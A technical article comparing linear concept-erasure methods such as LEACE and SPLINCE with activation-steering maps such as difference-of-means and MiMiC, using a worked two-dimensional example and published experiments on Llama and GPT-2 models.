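The point (2,2) lies to the right of the overall mean, which suggests class 1. But it is also high up, and in both classes high points tend to lie further right. The two pieces of evidence cancel exactly, so the best linear predictor from the first section gives it ½. LEACE does not move this point, while the orthogonal projection moves it to (1,2), which destroys information unrelated to the concept.

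The two projections coincide when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, that is, when a point's position along δ is uncorrelated with its position in every perpendicular direction. Gaintseva and colleagues identified the special case of uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, where every δ is an eigenvector. They also require the representations to have mean zero, because the usual way of deleting a steering direction adds no constant back. In the example, that deletion sends points to (0, x₂) and raises the objective from 2 to 3.

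An oblique projection can make vectors longer, which an orthogonal one never does. In the example, LEACE turns a displacement of (0,1) into (½,1). When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the representations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. To prevent this, they blended LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever the edited representations would have a larger total variance than the originals. Both matrices send δ to zero, so the blend does too, and the guarantee still holds.

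LEACE can't increase the variance of any coordinate on the data used to fit it, because a least-squares approximation never varies more than what it approximates. The growth therefore probably came from rounding error or from representations that differed from the fitting data.

### The oracle eraser

LEACE applies the same map to every input. An edit that also uses each input's true class can make the class means equal with a smaller change.

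Suppose an edit moves all the class means to a common point m. The points of class j must then move by m − μⱼ on average. Moving every point in the class by exactly that vector minimises the mean squared distance moved, because any variation around the average adds to it. The mean squared distance over all classes is then the sum of pⱼ‖m − μⱼ‖², which is smallest when m is the overall mean μ. Translating each class from its own mean to the overall mean therefore equalises the means with the smallest mean squared distance of any edit, affine or not.

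EleutherAI reaches the same edit through regression. It predicts X from the label Z, subtracts the prediction and adds back the overall mean:

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]),

where Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the label. If Z is a single 0-or-1 label, Σ_XZ is Var(Z)δ and Σ_ZZ is Var(Z). The variances cancel, leaving

X′ = X + (E[Z] − Z)δ.

If the two classes are equally common, class 0 moves by δ/2 and class 1 by −δ/2. Otherwise, the rarer class moves further. For example, if class 1 makes up 10% of the data, it moves by −0.9δ and class 0 moves by 0.1δ.

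In the example, the oracle eraser moves class 0 one unit to the right and class 1 one unit to the left, at a cost of 1. All the edits below put both class means at (1,0):

| Edit | New position of (x₁, x₂) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the overall mean | (1, 0) | 4 |
| Orthogonal projection | (1, x₂) | 2 |
| LEACE | (1 + x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 |
| Oracle eraser | (x₁ + 1, x₂) in class 0, (x₁ − 1, x₂) in class 1 | 1 |

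LEACE and the oracle eraser are more alike than their formulas suggest. Let ẑ(x) be the best linear prediction of the label under squared error, and R² the fraction of the label's variance that it explains. Since the weights of ẑ are Var(Z)Σ⁻¹δ, the two-class LEACE formula can be rearranged into

r(x) = x + (E[Z] − ẑ(x))δ / R².

This is the oracle eraser with a predicted label in place of the true one. The division by R² is needed because the average prediction differs less between the classes than the true label does. In the example, the average prediction is ⅙ in class 0 and ⅚ in class 1, a difference of ⅔, so without the division the edit would close only two thirds of the gap between the class means.

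The same calculation shows that LEACE's mean squared change to the representations is exactly 1/R² times the oracle eraser's. In the example, R² is ⅔, so the ratio is 1.5. For the orthogonal projection, which uses only x₁ to predict the concept, R² is ½ and the ratio is 2. For a given distance between the class means, then, LEACE changes the representations least when the concept is easiest to predict.

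LEACE and the oracle eraser make the same edit when a linear predictor can recover the label perfectly from the representation. Belrose and colleagues illustrate oblique projections with a coordinate X₁ and a label Z that are independently −1 or 1, and a second coordinate X₂ = X₁ + Z. Deleting X₂ erases the concept with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces X₂ with X₁, which reduces the mean squared change to 1. The oracle eraser does the same, because the label is exactly X₂ − X₁.

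The oracle eraser works only when labels are available during the edit, as they often are in interpretability research. It can also make the concept easier to predict with a nonlinear model.

### Earlier erasers

Methods that came before LEACE can also be classified by whether they satisfy the condition on P. Mean projection, proposed by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, applies a single projection with the matrix I − δδᵀ/(δᵀδ). This matrix sends δ to zero, so it satisfies the condition exactly. In the example, the mean squared change to the representations is 2 when a constant is added to preserve the overall mean.

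Spectral attribute removal (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) finds the directions in which the representation covaries most strongly with the label and projects them out orthogonally. The user chooses how many directions to remove. With two classes there is only one such direction, δ, and the method is the same as mean projection. With more classes, it satisfies the condition only if the user removes every direction with non-zero covariance, a version that Belrose and colleagues call full-rank. If three class means form a triangle, removing one direction projects the triangle onto a line and generally leaves the means apart. Fair PCA can also satisfy the condition exactly.

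Iterative nullspace projection repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes its direction, but this only approaches equal class means. The direction that best predicts the concept is usually not δ, the difference between the class means. In the example, the best linear predictor has weights proportional to (2,−1). Deleting that direction moves the class means closer together, to (0,0) and (0.4, 0.8), but a new classifier can still reduce the squared error from 0.25 to about 0.232. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which leaves no information in the representation. A single deletion along δ would have erased the concept and kept x₂.

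The same thing happens on a larger scale in real models. Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, a language model with 768-entry representations. After 20 rounds, iterative nullspace projection had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the categories better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to delete 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories.

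### Using the remaining freedom to protect a task

The smallest change is not necessarily the least harmful one. If an employer removes gender from representations of biographies in which most of the professors are men, part of the difference between professors and other people disappears too. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed an eraser called SPLINCE that protects a chosen task. Let Y be the task label, such as whether the person is a professor. SPLINCE is the least-change map that satisfies two conditions:

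PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

SPLINCE adds the condition that the covariance between the representation and the task label stays exactly the same. Like LEACE, it whitens, projects and unwhitens, and with two classes it moves points parallel to δ. It moves them onto a different plane, one that contains the task's covariance directions. Such a plane exists only if no task direction coincides with a concept direction, since a map can't both keep a vector and send it to zero.

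In the two-dimensional example, the two conditions determine the map completely. If the covariance of the representation with the task label is proportional to (g, 1), SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (1 + g·x₂, x₂), at a cost of

1.5 + 2(g − ½)².

If g is ½, this is LEACE. If g is 0, the task direction is perpendicular to δ, but LEACE still changes the task covariance from (0,1) to (½,1), because it reconstructs part of x₁ from x₂. SPLINCE keeps the covariance at (0,1) and coincides with the orthogonal projection, with a mean squared change of 2. Holstege and colleagues point out that LEACE and SPLINCE agree when the concept and task directions are perpendicular after whitening, which is a different condition from being perpendicular in the original space.

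The cost rises quickly as the task direction approaches δ, and is already 14 when g is 3. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that any linear map of this kind must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the direction to keep and the direction to remove. When g is 3, ρ is about 0.95 and the minimum factor is about 3.2.

Holstege and colleagues prove that the extra condition makes no difference if someone then trains a new linear classifier on the representations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), provided the loss has a single best solution. All projections with the same kernel then lead to identical predictions. In the example, LEACE, SPLINCE and the orthogonal projection all discard x₁ and keep x₂, so a new classifier can undo any difference between them by adjusting its weights. Under these conditions, choosing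 the least-change map also has no effect on the predictions. The choice of map matters when the new classifier is regularised, or when the later layers stay as they were, as is usual in a language model.

Holstege and colleagues tested both situations. For the first, they fitted penalised classifiers to edited representations from two datasets. For biographies, they removed gender and predicted whether the person was a professor. For comments, they removed the language the comment was written in and predicted whether it was toxic. They varied the strength of the association between task and concept in the training data, and tested on data without the association. As the association grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and spectral removal, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-performing combination of task and concept labels.

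For the second, they edited the last layer of three Llama language models and did no retraining. The models continued prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The aim was to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep that of the facts. Before the edit, a one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by between 3.6 and 4.0. All three erasers brought this down to between 0.79 and 0.88, slightly past the value of 1 that would mean no influence. They differed much more in what they did to the factual score. The table gives the factor by which a one-point rise in it multiplied the odds:

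| Model | No edit | Spectral removal | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept the most factual influence in every model, but the amount still changed. The factor rose by more than half in both Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3, so preserving a covariance evidently does not preserve how the model uses it. The stretching described above may explain the increases, though the experiment does not test this. SPLINCE produces a similar exaggeration in photographs of faces when it removes smiles and protects glasses in a sample where the two are closely associated. The edit tends to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

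SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of the three models on another test, in which a model has to work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should beat LEACE, and that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where its larger changes can distort the representations.

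No choice of P can remove another limit, proved by He and colleagues. If the task and the concept are associated, an edit cannot hide the concept both in the whole population and among people with the same task label without also destroying the linear signal for the task. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women in a dataset are professors. If men and women had the same mean among professors, and also among everyone else, their overall means would differ by 0.6 times the gap between the professors' mean and everyone else's. Erasure requires this difference to be zero, so the gap must also be zero.

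SPLINCE keeps the gap, so it must leave a difference between men and women in the same occupation. If the gap is equally large for both genders, the mean for men must be lower than the mean for women in the same occupation by 0.6 of the gap, measured along the direction that indicates "professor". An employer who ranked candidates by how strongly their representations indicated "professor" would then place the average male professor below the average female one. LEACE has the same problem whenever some of the task signal remains after erasure.

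## Activation steering: moving one class's mean onto another's

An eraser can put the shared class mean anywhere. Least-change erasers put it at the overall mean because this requires the smallest change to the representations. In steering, the target mean is fixed in advance. For example, if class 0 is toxic text and class 1 is harmless text, the developer wants to move the toxic mean to μ₁ and leave the harmless representations unchanged.

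### The least-change steering map

Singh and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem. They apply an affine map Ax + b to inputs of the source class, here class 0, and leave the target class unchanged. Among the maps that make the two class means equal, they seek the one with the smallest mean squared change, the same measure that LEACE minimises.

Since class 1 does not move, the mean of class 0 has to land on μ₁. This requires b = μ₁ − Aμ₀, so a point x of class 0 goes to μ₁ + A(x − μ₀). Its displacement is

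μ₁ + A(x − μ₀) − x = δ + (A − I)(x − μ₀).

The first term is the same for every point, and the second averages to zero over the class. When one squares the displacement and averages it, the mixed term therefore vanishes, and the mean squared change within class 0 is

‖δ‖² + E‖(A − I)(X − μ₀)‖².

‖δ‖² does not depend on A. The other term is never negative, and it is zero when A is the identity. The best b is then μ₁ − μ₀, so the least-change steering map adds δ to every point of class 0.

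Singh and colleagues reach the same answer with Lagrange multipliers, which give the condition AΣ₀ = Σ₀, where Σ₀ is the covariance matrix of class 0. Their theorem covers only affine maps, but no nonlinear edit of class 0 can match the means with a smaller change either, because, as with the oracle eraser, moving all the points in a class by the same vector shifts the class mean while changing the points least.

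Averaged over all inputs, steering moves representations by a squared distance of p₀‖δ‖², which is 2 in the two-dimensional example. The oracle eraser, which moves both classes to the overall mean μ, has a mean squared distance of only 1. The difference comes entirely from steering placing the shared mean at μ₁ instead of μ. Placing it at a point m adds ‖m − μ‖² to the mean squared distance, and in the example μ₁ is one unit from μ. When the source class is rare, μ₁ is already close to μ, so the increase is small. If 10% of the data is toxic, the mean squared distance is 0.1‖δ‖² for steering and 0.09‖δ‖² for the oracle eraser.

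The optimal A is unique only if class 0 varies in every direction. Suppose instead that all of class 0 lay on the horizontal axis, with x₂ = 0. The map (x₁, x₂) → (x₁ + 2 + 5x₂, x₂) would then be just as good as adding δ, because the two agree wherever x₂ is zero. In general the solutions are

A = I + M(I − Q),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which class 0 varies and M is any matrix. (Singh and colleagues write the last two factors in the opposite order, which does not satisfy their own condition on A.)

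All these maps do the same thing to the data used to fit them, but they can treat new inputs very differently. A new point at (0,1) would go to (2,1) under the translation and to (7,1) under the other map. This matters in practice when datasets are small, since 500 examples of a 768-entry representation vary in at most 499 directions. *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models* (Singh, 2025) reports singular covariance matrices in settings with little data, and adds a small number to their diagonals so that the map that also matches covariances can be computed. The translation doesn't need this adjustment because it uses only the means, and it moves every new input by δ.

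### Guessing the class

The theorem assumes that the developer knows each input's class, but while a model is generating text, the developer has to predict it. For biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict gender from the representation, and steered the inputs that it assigned to the source class. Its accuracy on development data was 96.8%. For toxicity, they used a simpler rule and steered a hidden state whenever it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. They found that this rule controlled generation better than classifiers did, but did not explain why. One possible reason is that they fitted everything to the last tokens of complete sentences but applied it at every step of generation, and a simpler rule may transfer better.

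Mistakes in the guess leave part of the mean difference in place. Let a be the share of class 0 that the rule flags, and f the share of class 1 that it flags by mistake. Adding δ to the flagged inputs moves the class means to μ₀ + aδ and μ₁ + fδ, so the remaining difference is

(1 − a + f)δ.

If the classes are equally common, a − f is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 96.8% leaves 6.4% of δ between the class means. In the two-dimensional example, the nearest-mean rule flags every point with x₁ below 1. If the classes are bell-shaped, this rule is right 84% of the time, and the class means end up at 1.68 and 2.32 on the horizontal axis, about a third of δ apart. The best linear predictor is right 92% of the time, so flagging the points it assigns to class 0 leaves 16% of δ.

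So the steered representations are linearly guarded only if the guesses are perfect. A developer could make the two class means equal by adding δ/(a − f) instead of δ, much as LEACE divides by R², but the shared mean would then overshoot μ₁ whenever the rule flags some of class 1.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a probability. At each layer, a logistic classifier estimates the probability h(x) that a token's representation x comes from the source class, and the edit moves x that fraction of the way to its fully edited value. If the edit is a translation, it adds h(x)δ. The paper trains the classifier on each example's average representation, because it is often unclear which tokens make a sentence toxic, and then applies it to individual tokens.

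The classifier separates source inputs from a "control set" of neutral inputs that the edit should leave unchanged. The target class can serve as the control set if it is broad, such as harmless text in general. If the target is narrow, such as a set of refusal phrases, the control set must be separate. The developer wants to move harmful requests towards refusal without moving ordinary requests, which belong to neither class and so are missing from the two-class problem.

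The formula for the remaining difference also holds for graded edits, with a and f as the average values of h(x) in the two classes. When the classes are equally common and the probabilities are accurate, a graded edit leaves at least as much of δ as a yes-or-no decision at ½ would, because a source input with a probability of 0.7 gets only 0.7 of the shift. However, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues aim to reduce toxicity with as little damage as possible to the rest of the model's behaviour, not to equalise the means. Small shifts for uncertain inputs may well serve their aim.

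### Erasing first and then choosing the place

A map that doesn't use class labels can also put both means at μ₁, but it has to move some points in the target class, class 1. If class 1 varies in every direction, the only affine map that leaves all of its points in place is the identity, which doesn't move class 0 either.

To find the cheapest label-free map, write it as r(x) = μ₁ + P(x − μ), which sends the overall mean to μ₁. Both class means land there if Pδ = 0. The mean squared change is then

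‖μ₁ − μ‖² + E‖(P − I)(X − μ)‖².

LEACE minimises the second term under the same condition, so the best P is LEACE's. The map erases the concept and then shifts all the points so that their mean is the target mean. In the example, it sends (x₁, x₂) to (2 + x₂/2, x₂), and the objective equals 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The map requires labels only for fitting.

A recent steering method has the same form, with an orthogonal projection in place of LEACE's oblique one. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, object that the usual methods push every activation by a fixed amount, so that the result depends on where it started. Their "parameterized steering" sets the position along δ instead. With u as the unit vector in the direction of δ, the edit is

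x + ⟨u, μ₁ − x⟩u,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Inputs that start far from the target move a long way, and inputs that are already there do not move at all. In the example every point goes to (2, x₂), at a cost of 3. The user can also choose any other target on the line through the two means. Halfway between them, this is the edit that Karvonen and Marks applied to job candidates. Whatever the target, all inputs end up with the same position along δ, so the class means are equal and no linear predictor can recover the trait.

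A steering edit that equalises the class means removes the same linear information as erasure, so the two differ less than they first seemed to. Singh and colleagues argued that erasing toxicity could leave a model unable to tell toxic text from harmless text, but steering also removes this distinction. The only difference is that after steering, all representations resemble those of harmless text on average, while after erasure they resemble a mixture of the two.

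Simai and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear maps, using a network made of an encoder followed by a decoder. They assume that each representation is produced from a concept value c and other content u. They prove that if the encoder's output is independent of the concept and the decoder reconstructs the original representation perfectly, then giving the decoder a new value c′ yields exactly the representation that u and c′ would have produced.

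The proof also assumes that no relabelling of u leaves its distribution unchanged. To see why, let u be a fair coin. The encoder could store the coin as it is in class 0 and flipped in class 1. Its output would be independent of the class, and a decoder that knew the class could undo the flip. But decoding an input from class 0 as class 1 would turn heads into tails. The assumption fails for every continuous u, although Simai and colleagues call it mild, because exchanging the bottom 1% with the top 1%, and so on inwards, leaves the distribution unchanged. Neither equal distributions nor equal means determine which point should correspond to which. Both the translation and LEACE fix the correspondence by moving points as little as possible.

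### Adding δ to every input

The most common form of steering applies the same edit regardless of the input's class. In the standard procedure described by *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), one finds a vector, scales it to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds the result to every token's activation during generation. According to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), the difference of means is the most common choice of vector in language models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that applying an edit uniformly amounts to assuming that every input came from the source class.

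When that assumption is false, the edit does not match the means. In the example, adding δ to everything moves the class means from (0,0) and (2,0) to (2,0) and (4,0). The means are as far apart as before, and so is every pair of points. However strong the edit is, adjusting a linear predictor's constant fully restores its accuracy.

The table compares the edits on the example. Its last three columns give the mean squared change for points of class 0, points of class 1 and all points.

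| Edit | Class means afterwards | Uses the class when applied | Class 0 | Class 1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle eraser | both (1,0) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LEACE | both (1,0) | no | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Add δ to class 0 only | both (2,0) | yes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Erase with LEACE, place at μ₁ | both (2,0) | no | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Set the position along δ to that of μ₁ | both (2,0) | no | 5 | 1 | 3 |
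| Add δ to every input | (2,0) and (4,0) | no | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adding δ to every activation makes the largest overall change of any edit in the table, and it is the only edit that leaves the class means different. If the class is unknown and both means should end up at μ₁, erasing and then placing is better than adding δ on every measure except the change to class 0, which is slightly larger.

Singh and colleagues' theorem justifies adding the vector, at its original length, only to inputs of the source class. It does not justify the common practice of rescaling the vector and then tuning its strength.

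Unconditional addition can still be effective. When Singh and colleagues added δ to every hidden state of GPT-2, rather than only to those closer to the toxic mean, their main measure of toxicity fell from 0.33 to 0.28, though the text became less fluent. Part of this reduction may have come from toxic states that the nearest-mean rule had missed. But equal means cannot explain it, because adding the same vector to both classes left their means no closer together than in the unedited model. The later layers presumably respond to a representation's position, whether or not the other class has moved too.

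### How much of the mean difference survives

The edits so far differ in how much of δ, the difference between the class means, they preserve. Adding the same vector to every input preserves all of it, weak edits preserve part of it, and erasure preserves none.

Projecting out the steering direction replaces each representation x with x − ⟨x, s⟩s, where s is δ scaled to length 1. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this equals LEACE for centred and whitened representations by substituting those conditions into LEACE's formula. The whitening matrix becomes the identity, so the first and last of LEACE's three steps have no effect. The cross-covariance is a multiple of δ, so the middle step removes the component along s.

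Real representations are not centred and whitened, so LEACE has to estimate their covariance matrix. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples for this, but the estimate is needed only once per model and took less than half an hour for a language model with 14 billion parameters.

They also introduce a strength β, which multiplies the part of the representation that LEACE subtracts. If δ is the original difference between the class means, the new difference is (1 − β)δ. A strength of ½ halves the difference, and a strength of 1 removes it. At a strength of 2, the difference is −δ, so the classes have exchanged means.

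In the example, this swap sends (x₁, x₂) to (2 − x₁ + x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 6, four times that of LEACE. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the swap is the least-change affine map that reverses the sign of the cross-covariance. It works in both directions, which is often unwanted. An edit meant to turn horses into motorcycles in generated images also turns motorcycles into horses. Their own method, MidSteer, instead imposes a one-way condition. The edited representation must have the same covariance with the label "horse" as the original had with the label "motorcycle". In their experiments, the least-change map that satisfies this condition changed horses into motorcycles and left motorcycles almost as they were. The condition doesn't guarantee that motorcycles stay unchanged, however. Working through the formula shows that the representation's covariance with "motorcycle"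 stays the same only if the two concept directions are perpendicular after whitening. If every input were either a horse or a motorcycle, the directions would be exactly opposite, and MidSteer would become the two-way swap. If the target label is the same for every input, its covariance with the representation is zero and MidSteer becomes LEACE.

Covariances alone cannot distinguish erasure from steering, because adding a constant to every representation does not change its covariance with the class labels. LEACE and the map that erases and then moves every class mean to μ₁ both leave a cross-covariance of zero. They have the same matrix and differ only in the constant b.

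### Why δ can be a good direction when the model's own is unknown

Steering is meant to change what the model does, but the later layers may not use the concept the way the researcher's labels suggest. Suppose they use the concept through a score β·x + α, where β is now a vector of weights. Adding a step of length t along a unit vector u changes the score by t(β·u). The best u would point along β, but β is unknown.

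Under strong enough assumptions, δ is still the right direction. *Genesis Steering* (2026) assumes that the activations are distributed symmetrically about their principal axes (perpendicular directions along which positions are uncorrelated), and that an input's class depends only on whether its position along one of these axes exceeds a threshold. Reflecting the data across that axis then leaves each class's distribution unchanged, so the class means can differ only along the axis. The difference δ therefore points along it, perpendicular to the boundary between the classes, which is the shortest way across. The two-dimensional example does not meet these assumptions. Its best linear predictor divides the classes along the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 2, whose perpendicular is (2,−1), not δ.

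An EleutherAI blog post on steering gives an argument that needs no assumption about the shape of the data. The researcher's labels may be noisy, or may describe a concept that is only related to the model's own. For example, true-or-false labels for statements may contain human misconceptions. The argument assumes only that the model's score, whatever it is, predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would. EleutherAI calls such a score admissible. The loss must be convex and monotonic, meaning that raising the score never increases the loss for class 1 and never reduces it for class 0. Cross-entropy and hinge loss both qualify.

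The first step is to show that every admissible score has β·δ > 0. Suppose one did not. The average score in class 1 would then be no higher than the average in class 0, and the overall average would lie between them. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average does not lower class 1's score or raise class 0's, so by monotonicity the loss again cannot increase. Every example now has the same score, so the original score was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

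Adding δ therefore raises every admissible score for every input, and only positive multiples of δ have this property. For any other direction u, some β satisfies β·δ > 0 and β·u < 0. By a second theorem in the post, any β with β·δ > 0 becomes admissible after a suitable rescaling and a change of constant, so a step along u would lower some admissible score. Among unit-length directions, the direction of δ therefore has the best worst-case effect on admissible scores.

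The example shows what kind of score the guarantee protects against. If the model read the concept from x₁ + 3x₂, a step along δ would raise the score, but a step along (2,−1) would lower it, even though (2,−1) is the direction the best linear predictor uses. This score predicts the label very poorly, explaining at most 1/26 of its variance, but it is still better than a constant.

The second theorem is false for some of the losses the post allows. In the earlier example with hinge loss, the class means differed but no linear predictor beat the constant guess, so no score was admissible. The proof sets derivatives to zero, which fails at the corner of the hinge. The theorem holds with cross-entropy. The first theorem does not depend on the second, so adding δ is safe with either loss. Only the claim that every other direction is unsafe requires restricting the loss.

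The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. An admissible β can be arbitrarily short, so the worst-case effect of δ has no lower bound above zero. The effect can also be small when β is not short. If the model's score were 0.01x₁ + x₂, adding δ would raise it by 0.02, although the score typically varies by more than 1 between inputs. Such an edit would satisfy the theorem but have too little effect to be useful in practice.

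A researcher who thinks the model's score is probably close to the best available predictor might therefore prefer the Fisher direction, (2,−1), which separates the class means as far as possible relative to the scatter within the classes. *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, which steers a network that generates pairs of muons, compares the two directions and objects that the difference of means reflects only average responses, so large individual responses can cancel out. In the two-dimensional example, though, if the model does use (2,−1), a step along δ still has 89% of the effect of an equally long step along (2,−1).

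The hardest premise to accept for real models is that the later layers respond linearly to the concept. Singh notes in the thesis that transformers apply complicated nonlinear operations to their hidden states. If the score were linear, a larger step in the right direction would always have a larger effect. But when Ogasawara and colleagues steered a trait they call power, the effect peaked when they added about half of δ and then declined. A linear score may still be a fair approximation for small steps, but the theorem does not establish how small they must be.

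The premise that the score is admissible is weaker, but nobody can check it directly because the score is unknown. A linear probe that predicts the labels well shows only that the layer contains this information. The model may not use it there, or may use it to detect toxic text in the prompt rather than to determine its output.

The worst-case criterion also does not account for side effects. δ contains every average difference between the two sets of examples, wanted or not. If the toxic examples are more often about politics, then adding δ to reduce toxicity also moves the text away from politics. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tries to avoid this problem by penalising directions along which unrelated classes vary or lie far from the average. The resulting direction usually differs from δ, so it loses the worst-case guarantee but causes fewer unwanted changes.

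## Matching covariances as well as means

Adding δ to class 0 shifts the class without changing its shape. If one class varied more than the other before the edit, it still does afterwards, and a predictor given the squared coordinates can use the difference to help predict the class.

The two-dimensional example has not shown this so far, because both of its classes had the same covariance matrix. Suppose the class means stay at (0,0) and (2,0), but class 0 has the covariance matrix diag(1, 1) and class 1 has diag(4, ¼), where "diag" lists the diagonal entries and all other entries are zero. Class 1 is then twice as wide as class 0 and half as tall. The translation puts both means at (2,0), but the average of (x₁ − 2)² is still 1 in class 0 and 4 in class 1. If the classes are bell-shaped and equally common, the best rule is to guess class 1 whenever |x₁ − 2| is more than twice |x₂|. This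 rule is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the best linear threshold.

### Blocking quadratic predictors

A quadratic predictor is a weighted sum of the coordinates, their squares and their products, plus a constant. In the plane, it is simply a linear predictor on the longer vector

(x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²).

The linear guardedness theorem and its proof from Jensen's inequality therefore apply to the longer vector. No quadratic predictor beats the best constant guess under any convex loss if the class means of that vector are equal, but some quadratic predictor beats it under cross-entropy if they differ.

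Within a class, the average of a product xᵢxⱼ is the covariance of the two coordinates plus the product of their means. So if the squares have finite averages, the longer vector has equal class means exactly when the classes have the same mean and the same covariance matrix. With 768 coordinates, this means matching 295,296 distinct variances and covariances in addition to the 768 means.

### The MiMiC map

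Singh and colleagues derived a steering map, MiMiC ("minimally modified counterfactuals"), that gives class 0 the mean and covariance matrix of class 1. As before, the map is affine and changes only class 0. Among the maps that match both statistics, it makes the smallest mean squared change.

The condition on the means again determines the constant, so the map has the form μ₁ + A(x − μ₀). Writing Σ₀ and Σ₁ for the covariance matrices of the two classes, the edited class has covariance AΣ₀Aᵀ, and the new condition is

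AΣ₀Aᵀ = Σ₁.

Many matrices satisfy this condition. In the example, diag(2, ½) and diag(−2, ½) both do, though the second also flips class 0 from left to right. The constraints alone therefore don't determine A, contrary to Singh and colleagues' proof. The proof also treats the problem as convex, but it isn't, because the average of these two solutions, diag(0, ½), is not a solution. Their formula is still correct, but deriving it requires the least-change objective.

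Optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible, supplies the derivation. Suppose an edit moves a point X of class 0 to Y, and Y has mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁. Expanding the square gives

E‖Y − X‖² = ‖δ‖² + tr Σ₀ + tr Σ₁ − 2 tr Cov(Y, X).

Here tr stands for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, so tr Σ₀ is the total variance of class 0. The first three terms are the same for every edit that meets the conditions, so the smallest edit is the one that maximises the covariance between where points start and where they end, summed over the coordinates. In one dimension, the covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, because a correlation can't exceed 1. Scaling the distances from the mean by σ₁/σ₀ reaches this maximum.

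In more dimensions, an affine map has Cov(Y, X) = AΣ₀. Let M = Σ₀^½AΣ₀^½, which has the same trace as AΣ₀. The condition on A then becomes MMᵀ = S, where S = Σ₀^½Σ₁Σ₀^½, and its solutions are M = S^½U, where U is any rotation or reflection. Choose axes along which S^½ is diagonal. The trace of S^½U is then the sum of the diagonal entries of S^½, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of U. Since no entry of a rotation or reflection exceeds 1, the trace is largest when U is the identity. This gives M = S^½, and so

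A = Σ₀^(−½) (Σ₀^½ Σ₁ Σ₀^½)^½ Σ₀^(−½),

provided that the covariance matrices have inverses.

A Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in any number of dimensions) is determined by its mean and covariance. If both classes are Gaussian, MiMiC maps the distribution of class 0 exactly onto that of class 1, and it is the optimal transport map between them, a result Singh and colleagues trace to a 1984 paper by Knott and Smith. The derivation used only means and covariances, so MiMiC is the least-change affine map that matches them even when the classes aren't Gaussian. Nonlinear maps can't match them with less change, because only the part of Y that a linear function of X predicts contributes to Cov(Y, X). *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1982 result by Dowson and Landau for this more general optimality.

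In the example, Σ₀ is the identity, so A is the square root of Σ₁, or diag(2, ½). MiMiC sends (x₁, x₂) to (2 + 2x₁, x₂/2), at a cost per steered vector of

4 + (2 − 1)² + (½ − 1)² = 5.25.

Adding δ gives a mean squared displacement of 4, and matching the covariances raises it by 1.25. The map that also flips the class would give 13.25. If the classes have the same covariance matrix, A is the identity and MiMiC only adds δ. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to interpret ordinary steering as optimal transport between two Gaussians of identical shape.

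Knowing the class matters even more for MiMiC than for the translation. If a developer mistakes a member of class 1 for one of class 0, adding δ moves it by a squared distance of 4, while MiMiC moves it by an average squared distance of about 20 because it stretches class 1, which is already wide. This may be why MiMiC harmed GPT-2's predictions of ordinary text far more than adding δ did when Singh and colleagues applied each edit to every hidden state.

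A label-free affine map can't replace it here. To equalize the means, the map would have to ignore x₁, and to equalize the covariances it would then have to ignore x₂ as well, so its output would be constant. Label-free maps can match covariances only by discarding directions in which the classes differ, as one version of fair PCA does.

### When the classes still differ

MiMiC gives the two classes the same distribution only if class 1 was a copy of class 0, shifted and then stretched or compressed along perpendicular axes. This is always true of two Gaussian classes, but it may not be true of classes related by some other affine map. For instance, if class 1 is the mirror image of a lopsided class 0, the variances already agree, so MiMiC shifts class 0 without flipping it and the distributions still differ.

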